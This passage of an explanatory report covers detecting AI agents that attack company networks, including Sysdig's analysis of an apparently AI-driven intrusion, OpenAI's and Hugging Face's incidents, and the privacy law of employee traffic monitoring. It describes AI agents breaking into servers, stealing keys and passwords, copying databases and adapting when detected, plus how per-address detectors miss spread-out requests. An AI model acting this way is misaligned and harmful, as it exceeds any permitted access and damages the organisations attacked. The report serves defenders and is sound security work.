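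During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial language models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

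### The attack that Sysdig recorded

The owner of the agents that attacked Hugging Face later published a report, but defenders must usually work out from their own records alone whether an AI was involved. Michael Clark of Sysdig describes such a case, the May attack mentioned in the section on decoys, in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026).

The attacker broke into a programming server on 10 May at 18:23 UTC and began collecting passwords and keys within a minute. The attacker first used a stolen cloud key at 19:26, logged in to a second machine at 19:30, and copied the contents of an internal database over the next 113 seconds. Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but by his timetable it took about 69 minutes.

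Clark recognised the agent from the commands recorded on the attacked machines. One block began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". Other commands printed separators between results and shortened long output, which helps a program that has limited room for the text it reads. The attacker also used a password seconds after finding it, and asked for a database table that it had apparently only guessed existed.

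He acknowledges that any one of these signs can appear in a script written by a person. He bases his argument on all of them appearing within two minutes, in sessions from six addresses. It is a good argument that a model chose the commands as the attack went on, though nobody has confirmed this from the attacker's side, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks.

A network sensor would have recorded much less. The logins used SSH, which encrypts commands, so the sensor could not have read the note in Chinese or the separators. Source addresses would have helped little. Twelve requests to the cloud service came from 11 addresses within 22 seconds, so a detector that counts requests per address would have found nothing unusual. Grouping events by the key or account they used would have worked better, since all eight SSH sessions, for example, used the same key.

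Clark does not say when anyone noticed the attack, but the timetable shows when a response would have been useful. Once the database copying began, a person had less than two minutes to respond, so only an automatic block could have stopped it. But about an hour passed between the first search for keys and the first use of one, so an alarm about the search would have left a person enough time to cancel the keys.

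The other incident had similar gaps. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents stole the keys 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. At Hugging Face, 18 hours passed between the first leak and administrator access to several groups of servers. In these cases, the defenders' slow response to early signs was a bigger problem than the attackers' speed. Future attackers may not leave such long gaps, and two companies' experience doesn't show how long a typical gap is.

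### Detection after the incidents

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also reported attacks by AI agents. Enterprise DNA (2026), in a secondhand account of the institute's report, warns that agents with live internet access can reach real people and systems, so a company should grant that access deliberately rather than by default.

Darktrace's *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) uses the institute's findings to argue for behavioural anomaly detection, the kind of product Darktrace sells. The institute found agents that worked out new chains of attack and adapted when detected. Such agents are a good reason not to rely on signatures alone, but they could also adapt by making their traffic look more normal. Like other anomaly detection methods, behavioural detection should work better in a test environment than on developers' laptops.

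After its own incident, OpenAI decided to use several kinds of evidence together. Its plan includes detectors for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic, along with more sensors on individual machines, records of changes to accounts and permissions, and decoys. It is also developing a tool that can stop all tests of a certain type or all tests using a certain agent. This would shorten the last step of the response, which took staff from 19 July into the next day.

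### What the monitor learns about people

A detector that can recognise an agent can also reveal things about the agent's user. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers could pick out questions about money laundering from the same packet sizes and times that show a model call, and AgentPrint could tell from them which custom GPT somebody was using. An employer that stores these patterns to find unapproved agents could later use them to look for employees who ask a chatbot about an illness, a lawyer or a trade union. The classifiers would mislabel some employees, who might have no way to find out.

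In the European Union, traffic records that can be linked to an employee are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, may collect only what that purpose requires, and must tell employees about the collection. Consent is rarely a safe basis because employees can't easily refuse. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. Pausing an agent for half an hour probably isn't such a decision, but automatically suspending the employee who ran it could be. National laws add further requirements, as in Germany, where a works council has a right to help decide on technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour.

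The European Court of Human Rights set out further tests in 2017, in Bărbulescu v. Romania, a case about an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It said courts should ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, why the employer did it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The court distinguished between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content. Traffic analysis blurs this distinction, because a record of the flow can now reveal the topic even when the text is encrypted.

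United States law gives employers more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally prohibits intercepting communications without consent, but many employers obtain consent through a policy that employees accept. Some states require more. Since May 2022, for example, New York has required private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. A company with offices in several places may have to follow several sets of rules for one detector.

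There are practical ways to collect less:

- The sensor can calculate the detector's score as traffic passes, then delete the packet sizes and times after two weeks unless an alarm refers to them.
- Records can contain a code in place of the employee's name. An investigator looks up the name only for an alarm that needs it, and the system logs each lookup.
- Employees' own phones can use a separate wireless network without packet-level monitoring.
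- If the gateway decrypts traffic, it can leave out banking and health sites.
- An approved agent can keep its own log of tool use, which makes it less necessary to guess from packets what the agent did.

McDonald and Bar Or found that packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic, so deleting only the packet times wouldn't protect employees much. Totals for a whole connection reveal less, but they still show which service somebody used and when.

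Keeping records for only a short time makes investigations harder. OpenAI traced the first file that an agent left on its software server to 20 April, 90 days before the alarm of 19 July. Two weeks of records would not have reached back that far. A reasonable compromise is to keep flow records for a year, which a seasonal baseline needs anyway, and packet details for a much shorter time.
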